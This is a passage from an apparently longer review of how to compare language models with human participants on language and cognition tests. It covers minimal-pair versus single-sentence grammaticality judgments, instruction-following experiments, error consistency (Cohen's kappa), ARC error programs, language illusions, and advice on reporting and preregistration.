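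Hu and colleagues (2024) tested the same sentences with a different method. They paired each correct sentence with a minimally different incorrect one and checked which of the two the models assigned a higher probability. By this measure, the models were perfect or nearly so on most of the phenomena. The main exception was centre-embedding, where people were also near chance. The probabilities also matched people's judgments well.

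In their reply, Leivada and colleagues objected that people had judged sentences one at a time, while the models now had the easier task of ranking two. People can notice an error in a sentence without comparing it to another version. If probabilities reflect knowledge of grammar, they argued, some level of surprisal should separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. The best possible cut-off sorted only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly for the two GPT-3 versions, and between 55% and 61% for 13 other models.

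Part of the gap between the two sets of results comes from the format. Imagine a respondent who gets an impression of how good each sentence is. These impressions vary along a bell curve, and correct sentences average one standard deviation higher than incorrect ones. The same respondent would get quite different scores on three tests:

| What the respondent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Judges single sentences but says "correct" too readily, accepting 84% of the incorrect ones | 57% |
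| Judges single sentences with the best possible cut-off | 69% |
| Picks the better of two sentences | 76% |

A respondent can therefore know more than a low score on single sentences suggests, especially if they favour "yes". For the same reason, a model's score on pairs can't be compared directly with a human's score on single sentences.

The cut-off test has its own problem, because a sentence's total surprisal also depends on its length and on how rare its words are. Suppose a model gives "Every child has studied" 20 bits and the version with "have" 26, and gives "Every botanist has fainted" 35 bits and the version with "have" 41. The correct version is 6 bits lower in both pairs, but any single cut-off misclassifies at least one of the four sentences. A larger set with more varied lengths would make the result worse. The poor cut-off results show that surprisal is a poor direct measure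 of correctness, but they don't show that the models lack the rules.

Leivada and colleagues also suggest that models may prefer correct sentences only because such sentences are more common in their training text. Gulordava and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2018 by replacing the content words in agreement sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. The older networks they tested lost only a little accuracy on these nonsense sentences, so they weren't relying mainly on familiar combinations of words. That result covers only agreement, so each of the eight phenomena in this dispute would need a similar check.

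Leivada and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question of whether models judge sentences as people do, because a claim of human likeness requires both groups to do the same task. Researchers can arrange this in either format. Marvin and Linzen had people choose between two sentences, and people did the same for BLiMP, a collection of 67 types of minimal pair. Individual people agreed with the BLiMP answer key an estimated 88.6% of the time, and GPT-2 scored 81.5%.

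Researchers can also question both people and models directly. Ambridge and Blything (2024) asked GPT-3 to rate sentences on a five-point scale and found that its ratings correlated very highly with adults' ratings, although the study covered only one type of sentence. On a scale, a respondent who tends to say "yes" can still rate one sentence above another.

Hu and colleagues also asked direct questions of two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and both did better than people. Their critics reply that the test sentences were online by then, so the models might have been trained on them. The critics also dispute how Hu and colleagues scored strange answers. The instructions asked for "C" or "N", but Hu and colleagues accepted an answer in which one model wrote an unrelated sentence followed by "C". When the critics marked all such answers wrong, people again outscored the two older models.

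### Giving people the instructions used on models

Untested assumptions about human behaviour can also make a model's behaviour look strange. In 2022, Webson and Pavlick found that models did about as well on natural language inference with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with sensible ones. They took this as a sign that models don't use instructions the way people do, but they had not tested any people.

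For *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) collected 597 responses online and excluded 93 participants who had answered too quickly. Each person answered one test item before seeing any others, so that they had no more practice than the models.

In one item, people read a passage in which a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, followed by a sentence in which a female rabbit is a buck. Under a misleading instruction, they had to judge whether the two had many words in common. The answer to that question is "yes", but the answer to the inference question is "no", so the researchers could tell from each reply which task the person had done. They chose all the misleading items so that the two answers would differ.

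People generally did the task they were given. When told to judge whether two texts meant the same thing, they scored 0% on inference, which means they followed the instruction every time. GPT-3.5 scored 60% and GPT-4 scored 100%, so GPT-4 ignored this instruction. Across all the misleading instructions, though, GPT-4 was the most human-like of the four models, and its results varied a lot from one instruction to another.

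When the instruction between the two sentences was an irrelevant complaint about Middle English inflections, people surprisingly still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and scored 79%. The four models scored between 67% and 83%. People therefore also do inference when the instructions make no sense, so the 2022 study was wrong to treat doing so as a sign of a difference between people and models.

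The researchers also ran a small pilot in which students answered 32 items each. One student was told to judge paraphrases but received feedback based on the answer key for inference, and soon worked out the real task. Others were asked, without feedback, whether sentences were grammatically correct. Every sentence was, so they began to doubt that the question was only about grammar, and some started marking sentences down for being untrue. A grammaticality test with too few errors could lead people to do the same.

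Webson and colleagues conclude that giving a model examples is probably a better way to find out what it can do, since people in most experiments also get practice trials. They would still keep tests without examples, because many studies have found that models are insensitive to instructions in that setting.

### Giving models a second task

People rely more on plausibility when they are under mental strain. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tried to produce the same effect in models. They placed parts of sums between the words of sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", which then began "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model then had to say whether the bartender had blended the cocktail.

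In the three conditions, the model read the sentence without sums, read it with sums it was told to ignore, or solved the sums before answering. The important comparison is between the last two, because they use the same text.

Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, misread implausible sentences more often when they had to solve the sums. The effect was clear in GPT-4o, while the other two stayed close to 100% accuracy in every condition. The other four models did worse on implausible sentences as soon as the sums appeared, and solving them made no clear further difference, so the jumbled text alone may explain their drop in accuracy.

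The errors show that the three models were relying on the content words and on which events are plausible. The models often misread "The chef sent the friend to the gift", and GPT-4o also had trouble with "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Without the small grammatical words, these become "chef send friend gift" and "bartender blend cocktail", which describe sensible events. The models also tended to answer "yes" under load, as people do, which may explain some of the apparent misreadings.

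Emura and Sugawara tested 33 people on a version with easy sums, but kept only the 14 who met the accuracy requirements set for the models. The differences in the table are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Condition | Plausible sentences | Implausible sentences | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sums | 95% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Sums to ignore | 88% | 84% | 3.5 |
| Sums to solve | 82% | 75% | 6.4 |

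The pattern matches GPT-4o's, but the researchers considered the group too small for statistical tests. They interpret the results as evidence that human-like reading comes from limited mental resources. Three models out of seven are weak evidence for that, especially since nobody knows why GPT-4o shows the effect and GPT-4.1 doesn't. Solving the sums also adds another task between reading the sentence and answering, which might cause errors even if no shared resource runs out.

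The practical result is more certain. A model that reads a sentence correctly when that is its only task may misread it while doing other work, so researchers should report what else the model had to do during the test.

### What to match or report

Few studies can make every condition the same for people and models, but a test-builder can report the conditions that differ:

- **Practice.** Give both groups the same examples, or report how each does before and after seeing them. Lampinen's reanalysis shows why a human average over a whole session can mislead.
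- **Instructions.** Use the same wording, and try it on people before assuming how they will respond.
- **Time.** State how long people had for each sentence and each answer, and how late answers were scored.
- **Rereading.** Say whether people could look back at the sentence. A model normally can.
- **Reasoning effort.** Report the setting and, where possible, how much the model wrote before answering. GPT-5's results on garden paths depend heavily on this.
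- **Motivation.** Report people's pay, any attention checks and the length of the session. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people get tired over many trials and algorithms don't.
- **Form of the answer.** Use single sentences or pairs for both groups, and decide in advance what to do with unusable answers.

Matching the conditions for people and models is a mistake when the test is meant to study a human limit, such as memory. A psychologist studying how memory affects reading can't let people reread the sentence, because rereading removes the difficulty. To test whether a model has the same difficulty, researchers should let it read in its usual way, with every earlier word available. Shortening the model's memory to match people's would instead test whether that limit is enough to produce human errors.

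Test-builders who want to find out whether people and models know a rule should remove as many limits as possible from both. Many people could probably work out which animal bit which in the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog if they had a pencil and plenty of time. A fair comparison would then give the model examples and room to reason.

A company choosing an assistant needs neither arrangement and should test the assistant under the conditions in which customers will use it, even if the model could do better under others. Customers will type a question once, without examples, and the assistant will run at whatever reasoning setting the company pays for.

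## Scoring when both people and models make errors

Even under fair conditions, a person and a model that each get 80 of 100 items right may have missed the same 20 items or 20 entirely different ones. Comparing accuracy therefore can't establish whether the model makes human errors, or whether the errors all go in the same direction, as models' errors did on the HANS inference test.

Researchers can use several other measures. Each is based on a different kind of resemblance, and a model can score well on one and badly on another.

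### The gap between difficult items and their controls

The simplest measure is the gap in accuracy between difficult sentences and their controls, which Amouyal and colleagues used to identify their "sweet spot".

But two respondents can both do worse on the difficult items and still make very different errors. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open models text versions of 13 classic psychology tasks and compared the results with published human data. Three of the tasks show the problem:

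- In the Stroop task, people see a colour word such as "red" printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink. In the text version, a written label replaces the ink.
- In the n-back task, respondents see a series of letters and say whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier.
- In the digit span task, they repeat a list of digits forwards or backwards.

| Task and condition | People | Models (average) |
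|---|---|---|
| Stroop, word and colour match: correct | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop, word and colour conflict: correct | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| N-back, ordinary letter that doesn't match: wrongly called a match | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Digit span, nine digits forwards: correct | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Digit span, three digits backwards: correct | 96.1% | 61.1% |

Like people, the models do worse in the Stroop task when the word and colour conflict, and worse on backward lists than on forward ones. In the n-back task, both say "match" more often for lures, which are non-matching letters chosen to be tempting, than for ordinary non-matching letters. A scorer who checked only the direction of these effects would judge the models human-like and miss large differences. Conflict in the Stroop task lowers people's scores by about 5 percentage points and the models' by 37. The models also do better than people on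 long forward lists but worse on short backward ones.

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers adapted the tasks. The models could look back at every earlier letter and digit, whereas people had to remember them, and people never took the text versions. Many of the models could barely do the n-back task, and only 32 of the 54 responded "match" reliably more often to real matches than to other letters. But those 32 had about the same excess of false matches as the whole group, so misunderstanding the task can't easily explain all of the excess.

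Larger models were closer to people on some tasks but not others. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra Stroop interference fell to about 4 points, too little to distinguish from zero, while the excess of false matches in the n-back task was 35 points. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so these averages provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026, but their advice to report errors for each condition applies to any model.

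### Rankings of difficulty and spreads of answers

A rank correlation, such as the Spearman correlation in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), depends only on the order of difficulty. This makes it useful for comparing respondents of very different ability, but respondents can correlate highly and still differ greatly in accuracy, as o4-mini's results on the seven structures show.

A model that answers each item once gets it either right or wrong, so its items have only two levels of difficulty and many are tied. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Correlation* that researchers dispute how well rank correlations handle many ties. To reduce ties, a test-builder can run the model several times on each item or rank types of sentence instead of single sentences.

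Test-builders who use the distributional standard need a distance between two spreads of answers. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) concerns sentences of the kind "Every child climbed a tree", which can mean one shared tree or several. It compares people's answers with models' using a score based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two spreads and M is their average, then

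JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

where the sums run over the possible answers x. The result is 0 if the spreads are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose that 70% of people answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. One model always answers "no", and another does so 40% of the time. Both models differ from people by 30 percentage points, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.17 bits for the first model and 0.07 for the second. The first model's divergence is higher because it never answers "yes", the answer that 30% of people give. The choice between two reasonable distance measures can therefore decide which model looks more human-like.

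Researchers should calculate the distance between human and model answers for each item and then average the distances. If people answered "yes" to the first half of a test and "no" to the second half, and a model did the reverse, their overall proportions of "yes" and "no" answers would be identical even though they disagreed on every item.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to find out whether two respondents fail on the same items. They count two respondents as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong, so accurate respondents often agree simply because both are usually right. *More Accurate, Less Human* gives the example of two respondents who are each right 95% of the time and whose errors are unrelated, but who still agree on 90.5% of items.

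Geirhos and colleagues therefore correct for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If the two respondents' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The formula is that of Cohen's kappa, an older measure of how well two people's labels agree. For two respondents who are each 80% accurate, the chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Expected agreement is 0.68. On a 100-item test, κ then depends on how many of their 20 errors they share:

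| Errors in common | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 16 | 76 | 16 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer a more intuitive interpretation of κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two respondents are equally accurate, κ is the share of results, right or wrong, that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement. For example, a model would have a κ of 0.75 with an equally accurate person if it copied the person's results on three quarters of the items and responded independently on the rest.

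Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image recognition. One experiment used pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. The average κ between two people was 0.331. The average between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, was 0.066, and it was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, an ordinary network. The κ between the two networks was 0.711, so CORnet-S's design had hardly changed which pictures it got wrong.

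A high κ would not have proved that a network worked as people do, because similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same list.

Error consistency needs results from different respondents on the same items, which is awkward if each person sees only one test sentence, as in the seven-structure study. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) offers a way round this. If m is 1 or 0 for each item, depending on whether the model got it right, and p is the share of people who got it right, then

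κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the model tends to succeed on the items that more people get right. The researchers can therefore use a percentage for each item in place of one person's results. But if people split on many items, no model can reach a κ of 1, because it can't match both the people who were right and the people who were wrong.

### Where error consistency misleads

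κ is not useful near perfect accuracy. If both respondents get everything right, κ is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If only one is perfect, observed and expected agreement both equal the other's accuracy, so κ is 0. GPT-5 got every interference question right at its low reasoning setting, so its κ with people on those sentences would be 0 regardless of how people's errors were distributed.

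A large difference in accuracy also limits κ. Suppose that people get 30 of 100 items right and a model gets 90 right, and that people also miss all ten items the model misses, which is the closest match possible at those accuracies. People and the model still agree on only 40 items. Expected agreement is 0.34, so κ is just 0.09, and a reader who saw only κ would think that their errors were almost unrelated.

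Klein and colleagues recommend tests on which respondents score around 75%, and no more than 90%. When several models differ in accuracy, they suggest choosing items that people get right half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied results for every model. This makes κ easier to interpret, but κ is still limited by the model's accuracy, so a model that is right 90% of the time could reach no more than 0.2.

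Klein and colleagues also found that κ is very noisy. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference that earlier work had found between people and machines. They advise at least 1,000 trials per respondent. The seven-structure study has only about 40 sentences for some structures, which would make the interval about three times as wide as with 400. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of 52 image-recognition models, people still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people, but each model's interval overlapped those of the models ranked next to it, so the ranking of individual models was much less certain than the general finding.

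Error consistency also doesn't depend on which wrong answer each respondent gave. If the answer key for an inference item says "neutral", a person who answers "entailment" and a model that answers "contradiction" count as agreeing. This doesn't matter for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer.

For tests with more than two options, *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) proposes misclassification agreement, which applies the kappa formula only to the items that both respondents got wrong. Suppose a person and a model both fail on 50 neutral items, and each answers "entailment" on half of them and "contradiction" on the other half. By chance, they would give the same wrong answer on 25. If they give the same wrong answer on 40, their misclassification agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses this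 measure alongside error consistency. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends error consistency by including the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

### Errors as small programs

Two respondents can give the same wrong answer for different reasons, so some researchers try to reconstruct the rule behind each error. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) does this for ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. A puzzle has very many possible wrong answers, so researchers can learn a lot about a mistake from the exact grid a person draws.

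The method has four steps:

1. Start with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. Show a language model the puzzle, the program and someone's wrong answer, and ask it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer.
3. Run each changed program and discard it if its output doesn't match the wrong answer. On larger grids, the researchers allow up to two cells to differ.
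4. Compare the remaining programs with the correct one.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer fits a rule that colours the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third, so people who gave this answer may have settled on it before checking all the examples. This would be a characteristic error in the same sense as misreading a garden-path sentence.

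After the researchers removed probable misclicks and copied grids, the method found programs for 49% of the remaining human errors. It also found programs for 52% to 63% of the errors made by two open models, one of which ran at three levels of reasoning effort. For both people and models, these programs tended to be simpler than the correct ones and often fitted some but not all of the examples. The most common mistake in both groups was relying on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how often it occurred.

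LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. For each error program, they counted how many more or fewer times it used each of 160 basic operations than the correct program. They tested the classifiers on 56 puzzles that people and every model configuration had sometimes got wrong, always using puzzles left out of training. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen machine error as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human error on the same puzzle. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

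| Errors compared with human errors | Model accuracy on all puzzles | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All model configurations together | 25% to 81% | 0.65–0.69 |
| Configurations less accurate than people | 25% and 51% | 0.68–0.77 |
| Configurations more accurate than people | 72% and 81% | 0.57–0.63 |

People averaged about 60% on a single attempt. Classifiers could tell the weaker configurations' errors from human errors fairly well, but did not reliably beat guessing on the stronger configurations' errors. Machine errors more often involved added arithmetic, while human errors more often involved skipping a single step of drawing or colouring.

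This doesn't prove that the stronger models reason as people do. The classifiers used only counts of operations, and a more detailed description might have revealed differences. The strong models also made few errors on the shared puzzles. Different language models wrote the programs for human and machine errors, so a classifier may have partly learned to detect which model wrote a program. But that problem affects every model configuration, so it can't explain why the weaker ones were easier to identify.

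A program can also reproduce an error without being the rule the person followed. When the researchers tested the method on errors made by known programs, it could reproduce nearly all the wrong grids but recovered the original program only about two thirds of the time.

The stronger models' errors looked fairly human, but the puzzles that were hard for people weren't the same ones that were hard for the models. The rank correlation between people's and a model's success on each puzzle was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. A researcher who used only the ranking would therefore see less similarity between people and models than one who used only the classifier.

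People and models may fail on more of the same items in other kinds of reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem often made people and models fail in similar ways.

### One experiment, two verdicts

The choice of measure can matter even when the sentences and the comparison stay the same. Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on three language illusions, with 32 items for each. Two were the illusions in the Russia sentence and the head injury sentence, and the third was the one in "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". "Ever" needs a negative that applies to it, as in "No hunter will ever shoot a bear". The "no" before "villager" doesn't apply to "ever" because it is inside another clause, but people often accept the sentence when they have to judge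 it quickly.

The researchers counted a model as tricked if it rated the illusion better than a plainly bad control sentence. For the hunter, the control replaced "no villager" with "the villager". They rated each sentence in two ways. One was the surprisal of a single important word, such as "ever". The other was perplexity, which is based on the average surprisal of all N words in the sentence:

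perplexity = 2^((surprisal of word 1 + … + surprisal of word N) / N)

A lower number means a better rating on both measures.

| Illusion | Tricked, judging by the whole sentence | Tricked, judging by one word |
|---|---|---|
| More people have been to Russia than I have | BERT, RoBERTa | None |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | None | RoBERTa, GPT-3 |
| The hunter who no villager believed … will ever shoot a bear | None | All four |

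Zhang and colleagues tentatively concluded that grammatical illusions like the hunter sentence trick models more easily than illusions of meaning do. That conclusion depends on the single-word measure. On the whole-sentence measure, the hunter illusion tricked no models and the Russia illusion tricked two.

Zhang and colleagues left the reason for the disagreement open. One likely cause for the hunter sentence is that the phrase "who no villager believed" is unusual, which makes the whole sentence less probable even if "no" makes the later "ever" more probable. The single-word measure avoids this problem but suits the Russia sentence badly, because the final "have" is predictable and the fault is in the comparison as a whole.

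The single-word result also looked less human-like once the researchers added a condition in which people don't make the error. They replaced "no villager" with a clause containing "never", and all four models still made the error.

These models are old, but newer work has the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote far more before answering questions about sentences like "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did" than about control sentences. It may have written more because the sentences confused it or because it detected the fault in them.

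Hou and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they measured how well models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.57 when models stated their confidence in words or numbers, against 0.71 for people. For the 48 models where the researchers could calculate an AUC from the probabilities behind the answers, it was also about 0.71. A model choosing between options may favour whichever comes first, so *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) presents each pair of sentences in both orders and reports how often the model's choice stays the same.

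### Reporting accuracy and likeness separately

Test-builders can avoid much of this confusion by reporting two scores for each condition: accuracy against an answer key with a stated standard of correctness, and similarity to human responses on a named measure that suits the test's purpose. Researchers who simulate a population need to measure the distance between the distributions of human and model answers, while those who want to know whether a model fails on the same sentences as people need to measure error consistency.

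Accuracy and resemblance to people should not be added into one score. A model could regain points lost for wrong answers if people also got those items wrong, and readers couldn't tell whether a middling total came from accuracy or resemblance.

The table shows what a report might look like, using invented numbers:

| | Difficult sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 40% | 90% |
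| Model accuracy | 70% | 95% |
| κ between the model and people | 0.20 | Too few errors |
| Highest κ possible at these accuracies | 0.44 | Too few errors |
| κ between one person and the others | 0.45 | Too few errors |

This model is more accurate than people in both conditions. On the difficult sentences, its errors overlap with theirs somewhat more than expected by chance, but less than one person's errors overlap with other people's. The fourth row shows that part of the shortfall comes from the model's higher accuracy, not just from different errors. A full report would also give confidence intervals.

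The last row sets a realistic ceiling, since we can hardly expect a model to resemble people more than they resemble one another. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares 20 models with people who answered questions about pictures under several viewing conditions. The best combinations of model and viewing condition reached a κ of about 0.4. Agreement between one participant and the others reached a κ of 0.63, but fell to between 0.37 and 0.39 when people saw the pictures only briefly. A κ of 0.4 is therefore well below the ceiling when people agree most, but level with it when they see the pictures only briefly.

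A single ceiling for a whole test can also mislead. Elangovan and colleagues examined items from MNLI that five people had labelled, using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Across all the items, people's agreement with one another was 0.70, and a Claude model's agreement with the majority of people was 0.72, so the model seemed to have reached the human ceiling. The picture changed when the researchers grouped the items by how far people agreed:

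| Items | Agreement among people | Agreement between the model and the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people gave the same label | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four people gave the same label | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model scored below people on the clear items, but including the disputed items in the average obscured this gap. But the human score of 1.00 on the clear items was guaranteed, because the researchers chose them for their unanimous labels. A new person would probably disagree on a few. A majority label is also less noisy than one person's label, so a model compared with the majority has an advantage over people compared with one another. A fairer human ceiling would compare each person with the majority of the others.

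One objection to reporting two scores is that authors can advertise whichever one flatters their model. A company could call an accurate model better than people, or call an inaccurate model's mistakes human-like. The number of possible measures makes this worse. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compares people's answers to a questionnaire with a language model's answers under many settings and prompts. On its distance measure, two halves of the human sample were 0.05 apart, while most model configurations were between 0.04 and 0.36 from people. An author could therefore choose a configuration that matched people about as closely as the two halves matched each other, or one that was much further away.

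Reporting only one score wouldn't prevent selective claims, because authors would still choose which one to report. If Zhang and colleagues had published only one of their two measures, readers couldn't have known that the other led to a different conclusion. Requiring authors to publish both scores makes selective claims easier to spot, although advertisers could still quote only the better one.

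*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that, as a further safeguard, researchers publish their plans before collecting results, including the model, the prompt, the measure and how they will treat unusable answers. For a language test, they should also name the standard behind the answer key and specify which of the two scores they will use to judge the main claim.

Preregistration is easier to get around with models than with people, because anyone with access to a model can run the whole test in an afternoon and register a plan afterwards. A psychologist would have to recruit new participants to try out an analysis in secret. This is another reason to publish individual answers, as Tedeschi and colleagues recommend, and to do so for models as well as people. Readers who doubt the choice of score can then calculate the others.
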